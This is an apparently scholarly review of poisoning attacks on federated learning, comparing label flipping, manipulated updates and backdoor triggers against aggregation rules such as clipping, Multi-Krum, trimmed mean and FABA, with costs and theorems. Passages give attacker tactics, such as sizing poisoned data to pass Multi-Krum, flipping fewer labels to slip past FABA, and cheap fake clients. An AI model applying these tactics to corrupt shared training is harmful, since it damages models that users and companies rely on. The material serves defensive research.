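Keyboard models are trained on far fewer than a billion devices. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, explain that Google trains separate models for different languages and places, each on an estimated 0.8 million to 16.6 million devices. For the smallest population, 0.1 per cent is 800 phones, which would cost $20,000 at $25 each. The attacker would still have to make them pass for ordinary phones in that region, but a small company could afford to buy them.

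### Matching the amount of poison to the rule

Shejwalkar and colleagues used two kinds of label flipping. The static kind, the "inverse" flip, reverses the order of the classes. In the dynamic kind, the attacker trains a stand-in model on whatever clean data the compromised phones hold, then relabels each example with the class to which the stand-in gives the lowest probability. They report whichever kind worked better on each dataset.

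The attack differs from earlier ones in how much flipped data it uses. A client that trains on more flipped examples produces a larger update, which does more damage if the server accepts it. To get enough examples, the attackers pool the data from all their phones, flip the labels, and add copies with random noise.

Shejwalkar and colleagues use as much flipped data as possible against plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean. Clipping shortens the resulting update but leaves it pointing in a harmful direction. An attacker needs to use less data against Multi-Krum. On handwritten characters, where honest clients hold about 20 examples each, Multi-Krum accepted most poisoned updates that came from about 10 flipped examples, but rejected most of them once the poisoned dataset was slightly larger than the honest average. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore tried amounts between half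 and three times that average, ten times each, and reported the most damaging result.

So this attacker knows which rule the server uses, despite seeing nothing of the model. Picking the most damaging result afterwards gives the attack another advantage that a real attacker would lack. Both choices favour the attack, which makes its weak results more convincing.

The dynamic flip also works best if the attacker knows the network's architecture. When the stand-in for the handwriting model had a different architecture from the real one, the attack did less damage. The static flip needs no stand-in, so the attacker doesn't need to know the architecture.

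### Three datasets and up to 34,000 clients

Companies don't publish the data on people's phones, so the experiments used public datasets, with classes spread unevenly among the clients. FEMNIST contains letters and digits handwritten by 3,400 people, and Shejwalkar and colleagues divided each person's data among ten clients. Purchase contains shopping records. The last two columns give accuracy under plain averaging.

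| Dataset | Classes | Clients | Clients per round | Examples per honest client | No attack | 0.1% of clients flip labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 62 | 34,000 | 50 | about 20 | 83.4% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 25 | 50 | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Purchase | 100 | 5,000 | 25 | about 37 | 85.4% | 85.3% |

These accuracies come from the paper's introduction and differ from figures elsewhere in it. The results section gives a loss of about 5 points on FEMNIST, from a baseline of 82.3 per cent, and the appendix gives a baseline of 81.2 per cent for Purchase. Whichever figures are right, the model still works, which contradicts the common belief that one malicious client can ruin a plain average.

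Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the attack's limited effect to the way the server samples clients. If 0.1 per cent of clients are compromised and the server samples 50 per round, only about one round in 20 includes an attacker, and the rounds in between can repair the damage.

But this explanation fails at the scale of a real keyboard app. Xu and colleagues describe rounds of at least 6,500 phones. Such a round would include six or seven compromised phones on average, and only about one round in 670 would have none. The attackers would still be weak, because they would make up only a thousandth of the clients in a typical round. Shejwalkar and colleagues' own tests also count against this explanation, since changing the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to label flipping.

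Their measure of damage also makes plain averaging look more robust than it is. They compare the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack, so a model that peaks early and then collapses still scores well. This matters most for model poisoning. In their attack on plain averaging, a compromised client multiplies its update by a very large number, and they say that one such client stops all further learning. With three compromised clients among FEMNIST's 34,000 (about 0.01 per cent), the server would pick one about twice in 500 rounds. The final model could then be useless, even though the introduction reports an accuracy of 73.4 per cent. Flipped labels do less sudden damage, so the measure probably distorts those results less.

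### Why a cap on dataset size helps

The label-flipping clients in the table each held 20,000 examples for FEMNIST and Purchase, and 50,000 for CIFAR-10, as many as its entire training set. A phone could hardly process that much in one round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the size of the average honest client's dataset a practical maximum and recommend that servers enforce a limit.

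If the server weights clients by the size of their datasets, a short calculation shows why a limit works. Let $m$ be the share of clients that are compromised, and suppose that each holds $s$ times as many examples as an honest client. In a large round, their combined weight is about

$$\frac{ms}{ms + (1 - m)}$$

The table applies this to $m$ = 0.1 per cent. The last column shows the weight of a single compromised client if one is selected for a round of 50.

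| Poisoned dataset, relative to an honest one | Combined weight in a large round | Weight of one attacker among 50 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 50% | 95% |
| 100 times | 9.1% | 67% |
| 10 times | 1.0% | 17% |
| Same size | 0.1% | 2% |

Without a cap, a thousandth of the clients can hold half the weight, which is roughly the point at which wrong labels start to outweigh correct ones. A cap at 100 times the average cuts their weight to 9.1 per cent, and a cap at 10 times cuts it to 1 per cent. A cap of 100 times is too loose for small rounds, because one attacker would still dominate any round it joined.

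The experiments may not have weighted clients by dataset size. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the server as unable to see how much data a client has, which suggests that every client counted equally. In that case, a large dataset would do harm by making the attacker's training longer. In the original method of McMahan and colleagues, a client's number of training steps is the number of passes times the number of examples, divided by the batch size. With the FEMNIST settings of five passes and batches of ten, a client with 20 examples takes 10 steps and a client with 20,000 takes 10,000. A cap on dataset size therefore shortens the attacker's training, and also reduces any weight the attacker gains from size.

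Shejwalkar and colleagues also varied the size of the poisoned datasets. With up to 1 per cent of clients compromised and datasets up to 1,000 times the average, they found negligible damage on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 under every aggregation rule. This is hard to reconcile with the 5-point loss on FEMNIST, where 20,000 examples is 1,000 times the average. They also say that the damage under plain averaging depends on the dataset and isn't always trivial. The case for a cap is sound, but these results don't show how tight it needs to be.

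Someone also has to enforce the limit on how many examples each client can contribute. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that clients declare the size of their own datasets and the server can't check, so a client can lie to gain more weight in the aggregate. Lying requires control of the client's software. An attacker who controls only the data can fill a phone with flipped examples, but the genuine software can count them and ignore any beyond the limit.

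*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) used a similar cap before anyone proposed it against poisoning. Each user had a weight of $\min(n_k/\hat{w}, 1)$, where $n_k$ is the number of examples and $\hat{w}$ is the cap, and each update was also clipped. This limited how much any one person could affect the model, in order to protect privacy, and the same limit restrains a poisoner. It also means that people who type a lot contribute less than they could.

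### Clipping does as well as the costlier rules

When 1 per cent of clients were compromised, ten times the supposed maximum for data poisoning, norm clipping, multi-Krum and the trimmed mean kept the loss of accuracy below one point in most settings, whether the attackers flipped labels or manipulated updates. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1 per cent of clients sending manipulated updates, accuracy did not fall with multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points with norm clipping.

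Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were no safer than clipping, even when the share of compromised clients was far below the 25 per cent they can tolerate in theory. With 10 per cent compromised, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10.

Clipping also needs far less computation than multi-Krum. The server checks the length of each update once, while multi-Krum compares every pair of updates. For a round of 5,000 clients, that is about 12.5 million comparisons, each covering every parameter in the model. Without an attack, none of the three rules reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by much, but plain Krum, which keeps only one update, reached 46.9 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent for averaging.

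Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean also need an estimate of how many attackers a round will contain, and random sampling makes that number vary. With 0.1 per cent of FEMNIST's clients compromised, a server that allows for one attacker per round has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one round with two or more attackers in 500 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues left the theory of robust rules under sampling as an open problem. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) has since analysed it for a server that must choose how many attackers to tolerate in each sample.

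When Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote, they knew of no production system that used anything but plain averaging. But in 2023, Xu and colleagues announced that every future launch of a Gboard neural language model would require a formal privacy guarantee, which Google achieves by clipping updates and adding noise. Google adopted clipping for privacy, but it is also the defence that did well in these tests. Gboard also makes each phone wait, for example 24 hours, before taking part again, which limits how often a poisoned phone contributes.

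### Consortia of up to 100 organisations

Banks or hospitals can also train a model together, with every member taking part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations, each holding data from many customers or patients. Some of these people supplied up to 100 times the average amount of data, with flipped labels. The attack had a negligible effect even under plain averaging, whether the poisoned records were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few.

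They didn't test model poisoning here because they consider it unrealistic. An attacker would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay there throughout training, or a member would have to breach its contract and risk prosecution. That judgement is about incentives, and it hardly applies to a member that quietly mislabels its own records. One such member would make up 2 per cent of a group of 50 organisations but 10 per cent of a consortium of ten, which is much closer to the sketch experiment than to a phone network.

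### Backdoors, fake accounts and small losses

These results do not show that phone networks are safe from backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, while untargeted flipping fails even without a defence. An attack on one class could also go unnoticed in their results. If FEMNIST's 62 classes were equally common, misclassifying every example of one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 1.6 points, less than the loss they describe as consistent with high robustness.

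The low ceilings also depend on the company keeping out fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that it does, and argue that a company with millions of fake clients should fix that before using federated learning. That advice is reasonable, but they don't measure the risk to less careful companies.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the cost of attacking with compromised clients, which have real data, and with fake ones, which don't. It assumes that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the target app and real data. A hundred compromised clients then cost $10,000, while a hundred fake ones cost $100. On CIFAR-10, when the server aggregated updates by their median and 20 per cent of clients were malicious, compromised clients cut accuracy to 10.6 per cent and fake ones cut it to 32.8 per cent. Combining one compromised client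 with 249 fakes, which were trained on synthetic images that imitated the compromised client's data, cut accuracy to 13.3 per cent for $250.

These attackers sent manipulated updates, which do more damage than flipped labels. But a fake client could also run the genuine app on data with flipped labels, and then the cost of breaking into phones would no longer limit the attacker's share of clients.

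It's also debatable whether a loss of two points is small. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks matter because a fall in accuracy from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 is significant for a real product. A competitor could profit from it, and the company might never notice, because it cannot know that 85 per cent was possible. By that standard, the losses on FEMNIST under plain averaging are a modest success for the attacker.

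### Later tests

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication in *Decoding FL Defenses*, which shares two authors with the original. They trained a language model on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, with about 300,000 users as clients and 50 taking part in each round. Under plain averaging, their attack had no effect when fewer than 2 per cent of clients were malicious (one passage gives 5 per cent), but it did serious damage at 20 per cent. The malicious clients sent manipulated updates, so flipped labels would probably have done even less damage.

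This is more reassuring than the original result, in which manipulated updates did some damage at 0.01 per cent. It can't hold for plain averaging in general, since a single malicious client can in principle move an average anywhere. The result depends on the attack used, and perhaps on the server's use of Adam, a training method that rescales the step for each parameter and so reduces the effect of very large updates.

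Other researchers have taken up the production settings but don't agree on what counts as realistic. *BadSampler* (2024) proposes a new attack and tests it within the paper's parameter ranges. *XFED* (2026) simulates 10,000 clients on the Purchase data but gives the attacker 1 to 30 per cent of them. Against a robust aggregation rule called SignGuard, its manipulated updates had an impact score of 22 with 5 per cent of clients malicious, and 73 with 20 per cent, which left the model nearly unusable. *XFED*'s results don't conflict with the paper's, because these shares are far above 0.01 per cent.

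Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree that idealised tests often overstate the danger, but consider it practical for attackers to compromise 1 to 10 per cent of clients. At 1 per cent, datasets only 100 times the average size are enough to give the attackers half the weight in a size-weighted average, so the cap on dataset size that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical would no longer protect the model.

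## When plain averaging withstands flipped labels better than robust rules

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that plain averaging withstands flipped labels as long as poisoned clients are rare. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) defend averaging for a different reason, which still applies when one client in ten is poisoned. They prove that averaging has a better error guarantee than leading robust rules if honest clients' data differ enough. The paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, extends a conference paper by Peng, Li and Ling with nearly the same title.

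### Ten clients and one parameter

Suppose nine honest clients hold very different data. For one parameter, five of them send 0 and four send 10, so the server's target is their average, 4.44. A tenth client has flipped labels and sends 0, which doesn't look unusual because most honest clients also send 0.

The average of all ten values is 4.0, an error of 0.44. The median is 0, an error of 4.44, ten times as large. The median would also be 0 without the tenth client, so the attacker didn't cause this error. The honest clients form two groups that disagree, and the median reflects only the larger group.

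If the tenth client could send −1000, the average would be −96 and the median would still be 0. The table adds the three robust rules that Peng and colleagues analyse. The trimmed mean here drops one value from each end. Centred clipping limits how far each update can lie from a reference point, then averages the results. The table uses a reference point of 4 and a limit of 10. FABA discards the update farthest from the average, recomputes the average, and repeats until it has discarded one update for each expected attacker. It then averages the rest.

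| Rule | Result if the client sends 0 | Error | Result if it sends −1000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.0 | 0.44 | −96 | 100.44 |
| Centred clipping | 4.0 | 0.44 | 3.4 | 1.04 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.75 | 0.69 | 3.75 | 0.69 |
| FABA | 3.33 | 1.11 | 4.44 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 4.44 | 0 | 4.44 |

FABA does worse against the milder attack. When the poisoned client sends −1000, FABA discards that value and recovers the honest average exactly. But when the poisoned client sends 0, the honest 10s lie farther from the average than the 0s do, so FABA discards an honest client's value.

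### What the theorem assumes

In Peng and colleagues' setting, every client takes part in every step, holds the same number of examples and has the same weight. At each step, a client computes the gradient on one of its examples, combines it with its earlier gradients, and sends the result to the server. A poisoned client may have any share of its labels changed, but it runs the genuine software. The server has no information about which clients are poisoned or how many there are. The goal is to find the model with the lowest average loss on the honest clients' data.

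Which rule has the better guarantee depends on two quantities. The heterogeneity, $\xi$, is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and the disturbance, $A$, is the largest such distance for a poisoned client. Both limits must hold for every setting of the model's parameters. In the example, $\xi$ is 5.56, while $A$ is 4.44 if the poisoned client sends 0 and 1,004.44 if it sends −1000.

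The error of the plain average follows from a line of algebra. Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned clients, $\bar{y}$ the average honest update and $\tilde{y}$ the average poisoned one. Then

$$\text{average} - \bar{y} = (1-\delta)\,\bar{y} + \delta\,\tilde{y} - \bar{y} = \delta\,(\tilde{y} - \bar{y})$$

so the error cannot exceed $\delta A$. In the example, 0.1 times 4.44 gives the error of 0.44.

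Peng and colleagues call an aggregation rule $\rho$-robust if its error never exceeds $\rho$ times the distance from the honest average to the farthest honest update. Its error is therefore at most $\rho\xi$. This bound does not depend on $A$, so it holds whatever the attacker sends, but it weakens as the honest clients' data becomes more diverse.

No rule can make $\rho$ arbitrarily small. Suppose the server receives nine 0s and a 1, and one client is poisoned. If the poisoned client sent the 1, the honest clients all agree, so the definition requires the rule to return exactly 0. But if the poisoned client sent one of the 0s, the honest average is 1/9 and the farthest honest update is 8/9 away from it. The rule's input is the same ten numbers, so it again returns 0, and its error is an eighth of that distance. With one client in ten poisoned, $\rho$ is at least 0.125. In general, it is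 at least $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when the poisoned share $\delta$ is at most a third, and no rule offers a guarantee once half the clients are poisoned.

The plain average has a factor of 0.1 in the same situation. Its guarantee is therefore better than any robust rule's if $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, and better than a particular rule's if $A/\xi$ is below $\rho/\delta$. For nine honest clients, one poisoned client and a model of at least nine parameters, Peng and colleagues prove values of $\rho$ of about 0.29 for FABA, 1.13 for the trimmed mean and 1.55 for centred clipping.

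Values above 1 are poor guarantees, since copying any single honest client's update would achieve 1. The robust rules often do much better than their guarantees. In the single-parameter worked example, the trimmed mean's guarantee allows an error of about 2.1, but its actual error is 0.69. Some of the average's theoretical advantage therefore comes from loose bounds for the robust rules.

### How far a flipped label can push

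The argument for averaging depends on $A$ being bounded, which Peng and colleagues prove for softmax regression, a single-layer classifier. The bound holds because a single label can push a class's score only so hard, and in this model that push is multiplied by the example's pixel values.

Write $m$ for the length of the average picture on a client, taking the client for which it is largest. With $K$ classes and no negative pixel values, the proof gives

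$$A \le 2\sqrt{K}\,m$$

The heterogeneity $\xi$ also scales with $m$ if each of the $R$ honest clients holds a single class that no other honest client has. In that case, $\xi$ is at least $(1-1/R)(1-1/K)\,m$. Peng and colleagues conclude that $A$ and $\xi$ have the same order when the data is heterogeneous enough and the pictures on honest and poisoned clients have similar brightness.

$A$ and $\xi$ can be of the same order and still differ by a large factor. Under the proof's bounds, with ten classes and nine honest clients, $A$ could be as large as $6.3m$ and $\xi$ as small as $0.8m$, a ratio of nearly 8. The average has a better guarantee than FABA only if the ratio is below about 2.9. Measurements were more favourable to the average: when Peng and colleagues gave each client one class and tracked both quantities during training, $A$ was close to $\xi$.

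If all honest clients hold similar data, $\xi$ is small, but a flipped label can still do as much damage as before. By the same argument, robust rules are then the better choice.

### What "order-optimal" means

Peng and colleagues measure learning error by the squared length of the gradient of the honest clients' loss, averaged over training. A value of zero would mean that no small change to the model could reduce that loss. More training shrinks this error only down to a floor, which is at most $15\,\delta^2A^2$ for plain averaging and $15\,\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule.

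They also prove a lower bound. Any algorithm that cannot tell honest clients from poisoned ones must, on some problem, have an error of at least

$$\frac{\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)}{8}$$

The proof uses the same argument as the example with nine 0s and a 1. In two situations, the server has the same collection of clients, but different ones are honest. The algorithm produces the same model in both situations, and that model must be wrong in at least one.

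A method is order-optimal if its error floor matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Averaging is order-optimal when $A$ is at most about as large as $\xi$. The constant can be large, since the ratio of 15 to 1/8 is 120. The theorem therefore shows that no other rule can improve on averaging's floor by more than a fixed factor in the worst case, but not that averaging is the best possible rule.

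The next table gives the floors when $A$ and $\xi$ have the same order. The last two columns ignore constant factors.

| Rule | Order of the floor | Relative to the average, 10% poisoned | Relative to the average, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 2.0 | 100 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 10 | 3.3 |

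With few poisoned clients, the trimmed mean and FABA guarantee error of the same order as plain averaging. The trimmed mean's guarantee breaks down as the poisoned share approaches one half, and FABA's as it approaches one third. The bound listed for the trimmed mean also omits a factor that, for a large model, grows with the number of honest clients.

The bound for the average holds for any poisoned share, even a majority, but it guarantees little when nearly all the clients are poisoned. In that case the bound permits an error of about $A^2$, which may mean that the model has learned the wrong labels.

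### Where averaging wins and where it loses

Peng and colleagues tested the rules with ten clients, one of them poisoned. They trained softmax regression and a two-layer network on MNIST's handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The poisoned client either applied the "inverse" flip or gave each example the label to which the current shared model assigned the lowest probability. Peng and colleagues also tested LFighter, a defence by Jebreel and colleagues that clusters the clients' gradients and discards the cluster that looks poisoned.

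When each client held a single class, plain averaging had the highest accuracy on both image datasets and against both kinds of label flipping. The trimmed mean failed on both datasets when the model was a neural network. With two or three poisoned clients out of ten, plain averaging still generally had the highest accuracy. But when the data was spread evenly across clients, most rules performed well, and plain averaging was visibly the worst for softmax regression.

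In the single-class setting, each of the ten clients holds all the examples of one of the ten digits, and the poisoned client's examples all have wrong labels. No aggregation rule can learn that digit from the other clients, which limits accuracy to about 90 per cent. Discarding an honest client also does more harm than usual, because no other client has examples of its digit.

A more detailed test varied the skew of the data and the share of labels flipped. The skew is set by $\beta$, a parameter of a standard method for dividing a dataset at random. At $\beta = 5$ the clients hold similar mixes of digits, and at $\beta = 0.01$ most examples of a digit usually belong to one client. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent, for the two-layer network on MNIST.

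| $\beta$ | Poisoned client's labels flipped | Average | Centred clipping | FABA | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 93.7 | 92.3 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 93.8 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 80.5 | 94.5 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 80.1 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 77.1 | 84.0 |
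| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 81.6 |

Plain averaging was best in 21 of the full grid's 36 combinations. Those include all six with the most extreme skew, but also all six in which no labels were flipped. When the poisoned client flipped every label, averaging was best only at the most extreme skew. LFighter was best at four of the other five skew levels and FABA at one. At $\beta = 0.1$, which is already quite skewed, averaging lost 11 points against a complete flip.

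Robust rules lost accuracy on skewed data even without an attack. At $\beta = 0.01$ with no flipped labels, the trimmed mean reached 80.1 per cent accuracy and the plain average 94.6 per cent. The median has the same problem in the worked example, where its error does not depend on the attacker.

FABA's results at $\beta = 0.1$ also fit the worked example. Its accuracy rose from 90.0 to 94.3 per cent as the share of flipped labels went from 60 to 100 per cent. Flipping every label probably made the poisoned client the outlier, whereas flipping only some left an honest client with unusual data looking more suspicious. An attacker who knows the server uses FABA might therefore do more damage by flipping fewer labels, much as the attackers in Shejwalkar and colleagues' study had to limit their poisoned data to get past multi-Krum.

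Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when the data is sufficiently heterogeneous, or when the disturbance is comparable to the heterogeneity. A server would struggle to apply this advice because it cannot measure either quantity without knowing which clients are honest. It would also need to be sure that every client runs the genuine software, since a single manipulated update can ruin an average.

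The limit on $A$ also depends on how clients train. In the theorem, each client sends a gradient averaged over its examples, so adding poisoned examples does not make the gradient larger. In ordinary federated learning, clients take many training steps before sending an update, and more data can make that update larger, so the cap on dataset size from the phone experiments matters here too.

Bucketing partly remedies heterogeneity while keeping some protection against extreme updates. The server averages small random groups of updates, then applies a robust rule to the group averages. If it pairs the ten values in the worked example at random, the median of the five pair averages is 5 in about 95 per cent of pairings, which reduces the error from 4.44 to 0.56. But a poisoned client then affects one in five of the robust rule's inputs instead of one in ten. Peng and colleagues mention bucketing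 but do not include it in their comparison.

### Networks without a server

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to networks whose participants, called agents, exchange models directly with their neighbours. Each agent takes a training step on its own data, sends the result to its neighbours and combines what it receives using either a robust rule or a weighted average.

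The weights each agent uses to average models add up to 1, and so do the weights that all agents give to any one agent's model. Mixing therefore leaves the average over the whole network unchanged. One poisoned agent among ten has a tenth of the influence on that average however the agents are connected, and the error floor is again of order $\delta^2A^2$.

Each agent applies a robust rule only to its own neighbourhood, so the rule's guarantee depends on the most heavily poisoned neighbourhood. Let $\delta_{\max}$ be the largest share of poisoned agents in any honest agent's neighbourhood, counting the agent itself. The best floor that Peng and colleagues prove for a class of robust rules including the trimmed mean and FABA is of order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$. Centred clipping falls outside this class because it does not always return the honest agents' value when they all have the same value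 and form a majority.

They tested three network shapes, each with ten agents and one of them poisoned:

- In the "two-castle" network, $\delta_{\max}$ is 1/9. The robust floor is about 1.2 times the average's if $A$ and $\xi$ are equal and constants are ignored.
- In the "fan", the honest agents form a chain and $\delta_{\max}$ is 1/3, which makes the ratio about 11.
- In the "line", the poisoned agent separates the honest agents into groups with no direct connection.

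The line network shows most clearly why averaging can help. A robust rule that discards the poisoned agent's model also discards what that agent has passed on from the honest agents on its other side. Averaging keeps that information, along with some of the effect of the poisoned data. This works only because the poisoned agent still follows the protocol, whereas an owner who controlled the agent's software could make it pass on anything.

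Agents trained softmax regression on MNIST and trained ResNet18, a deeper neural network, on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes. When every agent held different classes, the weighted average was the most accurate rule on the line and fan networks and among the best on the two-castle network. Robust rules again did better on more uniform data. FABA and a rule called IOS were the most accurate on the two-castle network when the data was moderately skewed, and rules such as IOS beat averaging on the fan when the data was evenly mixed.

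### Can poisoned data do as much as a manipulated update?

The case for averaging assumes that an attacker who controls data is weaker than one who controls updates. This is clear in the worked example, where the client with flipped labels cannot send −1000. Yet the conference paper by Peng and colleagues also described label poisoning as "equivalent to model poisoning attacks in essence", a phrase the journal version drops.

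*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies personalised federated learning, in which each user trains a personal model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared one. The paper proves that if an attacker can drive the shared model to some target by sending manipulated gradients, then some dataset would bring the model as close to that target as the attacker likes, even though the attacker's device runs the genuine software. The reverse also holds.

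The theorem assumes that each user's loss is convex (bowl-shaped), that the step size is constant, and that the manipulated gradients converge to a fixed value. It also assumes local PAC\* learning, which means that a user who supplies enough data consistent with some model ends up with a personal model arbitrarily close to that model, whatever other users supply. Linear and logistic regression have this property. Honest users benefit from contributing as a result, but an attacker with enough data can also acquire almost any personal model, which then influences the shared model.

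Farhadkhani and colleagues use this equivalence to derive limits on every defence against poisoned data. No algorithm can guarantee protection if half the users are poisoned. If $F$ of $N$ users are poisoned, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest users, which is one ninth of that disagreement when one user in ten is poisoned. Greater heterogeneity therefore weakens the guarantee that any defence can offer.

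The apparent conflict with the limit on $A$ arises because the two papers count data differently. Farhadkhani and colleagues add up the loss over a user's examples, so more data keeps the personal model closer to the attacker's choice. Peng and colleagues average over the examples, so no number of flipped labels can push a gradient past the limit. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that mislabelling random inputs could work in linear classification, but might take too many examples. In their test, the attacker chose the inputs as well as the labels, and the attack succeeded with 2,000 poisoned examples against 60,000 honest ones.

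Despite this equivalence, either attack can still fail. In the same paper, one attacker who sent manipulated gradients defeated ten honest users on MNIST when the penalty grew with the square of the distance between the personal and shared models. The attack failed when the penalty grew in proportion to the distance, which caps each user's influence on the shared model. Such a cap limits a data poisoner just as much.

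### The same worst case, but different generalisation

In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) later proved a similar result for ordinary federated learning. They showed that even when attackers can only poison data, defending against arbitrary updates does not increase the order of the worst-case error.

The proof has two halves. With $f$ of $n$ clients' datasets poisoned, every algorithm in a broad class must, on some problem, end with a loss above the minimum by at least the order of

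$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\zeta^2$ limits the average squared distance of the honest clients' gradients from their mean, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The trimmed mean, combined with momentum, achieves an error of the same order even when the $f$ clients may send anything. A defence specialised for poisoned data could therefore improve on its worst-case error by only a constant factor.

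This formula agrees with the one from Peng and colleagues, although it contains $\delta$ (that is, $f/n$) where theirs has $\delta^2$. The two measure heterogeneity differently, since $\xi$ depends on the most unusual honest client and $\zeta^2$ on the average one. In the hardest case, a small group of honest clients, about the same size as the poisoned group, lies far from the rest. Then $\zeta^2$ is roughly $\delta\xi^2$, so $\delta\zeta^2$ is roughly $\delta^2\xi^2$.

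The conclusions don't conflict either. The 2024 proof shows that a robust rule can achieve the best possible order against any attacker. Peng and colleagues show that the average achieves it too, but only if the attacker's disturbance is limited. The worst-case theorems don't establish which does better in practice, because that depends on constant factors and the particular dataset. The 2024 attacker can also replace whole examples, while a label flipper has to keep the inputs, so the worst possible dataset may be one that relabelling can't produce.

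The 2024 paper also compares poisoning all the data on a few clients with poisoning a few examples on every client. In the second case, the error depends on the variation within each client's data, not on differences between clients. On heterogeneous data, the same number of poisoned examples can therefore do more harm if concentrated on a few clients.

These results concern optimisation error, which is how far the model falls short of the best fit to the honest training data. A model can fit that data well and still do badly on new examples. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) study this generalisation error in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* and find a gap between the two attackers. They looked for one because experiments had consistently shown worse performance on unseen data under arbitrary updates than under data poisoning.

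Uniform stability is the most that the loss on any input can change when somebody replaces one honest training example. A small value guarantees a small generalisation error. For convex losses, data poisoning by $f$ of $n$ clients increases this value by a term of order $f/(n-f)$. When at least a third of the clients send arbitrary updates, the increase is at least of order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. If 40 of 100 clients misbehave, these expressions equal 0.67 and 1.41 before constant factors.

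The gap exists because an attacker who controls updates can watch training and react. If a single honest example changes, the honest updates change slightly, and the attacker can respond with a completely different update. An attacker who controls only data has to choose the dataset before training starts, so the gradients from that data change only as the model changes.

Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound for arbitrary updates when fewer than a third of the clients misbehave. When one client in ten misbehaves, the data-poisoning term is 0.11 and the upper bound for arbitrary updates is 0.33, but the true value for arbitrary updates could be lower. The gap between the two is therefore unproven for the small shares of clients that most attackers could realistically control. The comparison also doesn't show how well plain averaging generalises, because it uses SMEA, a robust rule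 that averages the $n-f$ updates that agree best.

### Deep networks and backdoors

Deep networks break some of the assumptions behind each theorem. The bounds on $\xi$ and $A$ must hold for all parameter values, but in a network with several layers, the gradient for an early layer includes the weights of later ones, so it can grow without limit as those weights do. Peng and colleagues found that both quantities stayed bounded during their training runs, which supports the assumption in those cases but does not prove it. A small gradient is also a weaker result for a deep network, because training can settle at a poor model.

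The 2022 equivalence requires convex losses, which deep networks do not have. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that these networks generally fail the condition used to prove local PAC\* learning. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function, so the data cannot identify one correct set of parameters. They say the theory essentially applies to the last layer if the earlier layers are frozen, as in the sketch classifier of Perifanis and Pavlidis. But the attacker would have to produce inputs that the frozen layers turn into lists of numbers the attacker has chosen, and relabelling existing doodles cannot do this.

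The 2024 proof allows some non-convex losses, but it requires the gradient to vanish only where the loss is lowest, and a deep network's gradient can vanish elsewhere. The tight bounds of Boudou and colleagues are for convex losses.

Backdoors fall outside the guarantees for another reason. The 2022 equivalence doesn't protect against them, because it concerns how close an attacker can bring the shared model to a chosen target. The other three theorems measure the model by the honest clients' objective or data, and no honest example carries the trigger, so a model could have zero gradient on that data and still contain a backdoor. In the sketch experiment, the trigger attack barely affected clean accuracy. The 2026 paper by Peng and colleagues accordingly states that it mainly considers untargeted attacks.

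For a trigger, the argument can instead favour the median over averaging. Suppose one parameter responds only to a yellow square. The nine honest clients have never seen the square and send 0, while the poisoned client sends 1. The average is 0.1, which moves the model towards the backdoor every round, but the median is 0. Because the honest clients agree, the median loses nothing by ignoring the poisoned one. In a real network, though, a trigger usually affects many parameters that also respond to ordinary pictures, and the honest clients can disagree on those parameters by much more than the trigger's effect.

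## Seventeen defences compared on the same attacks

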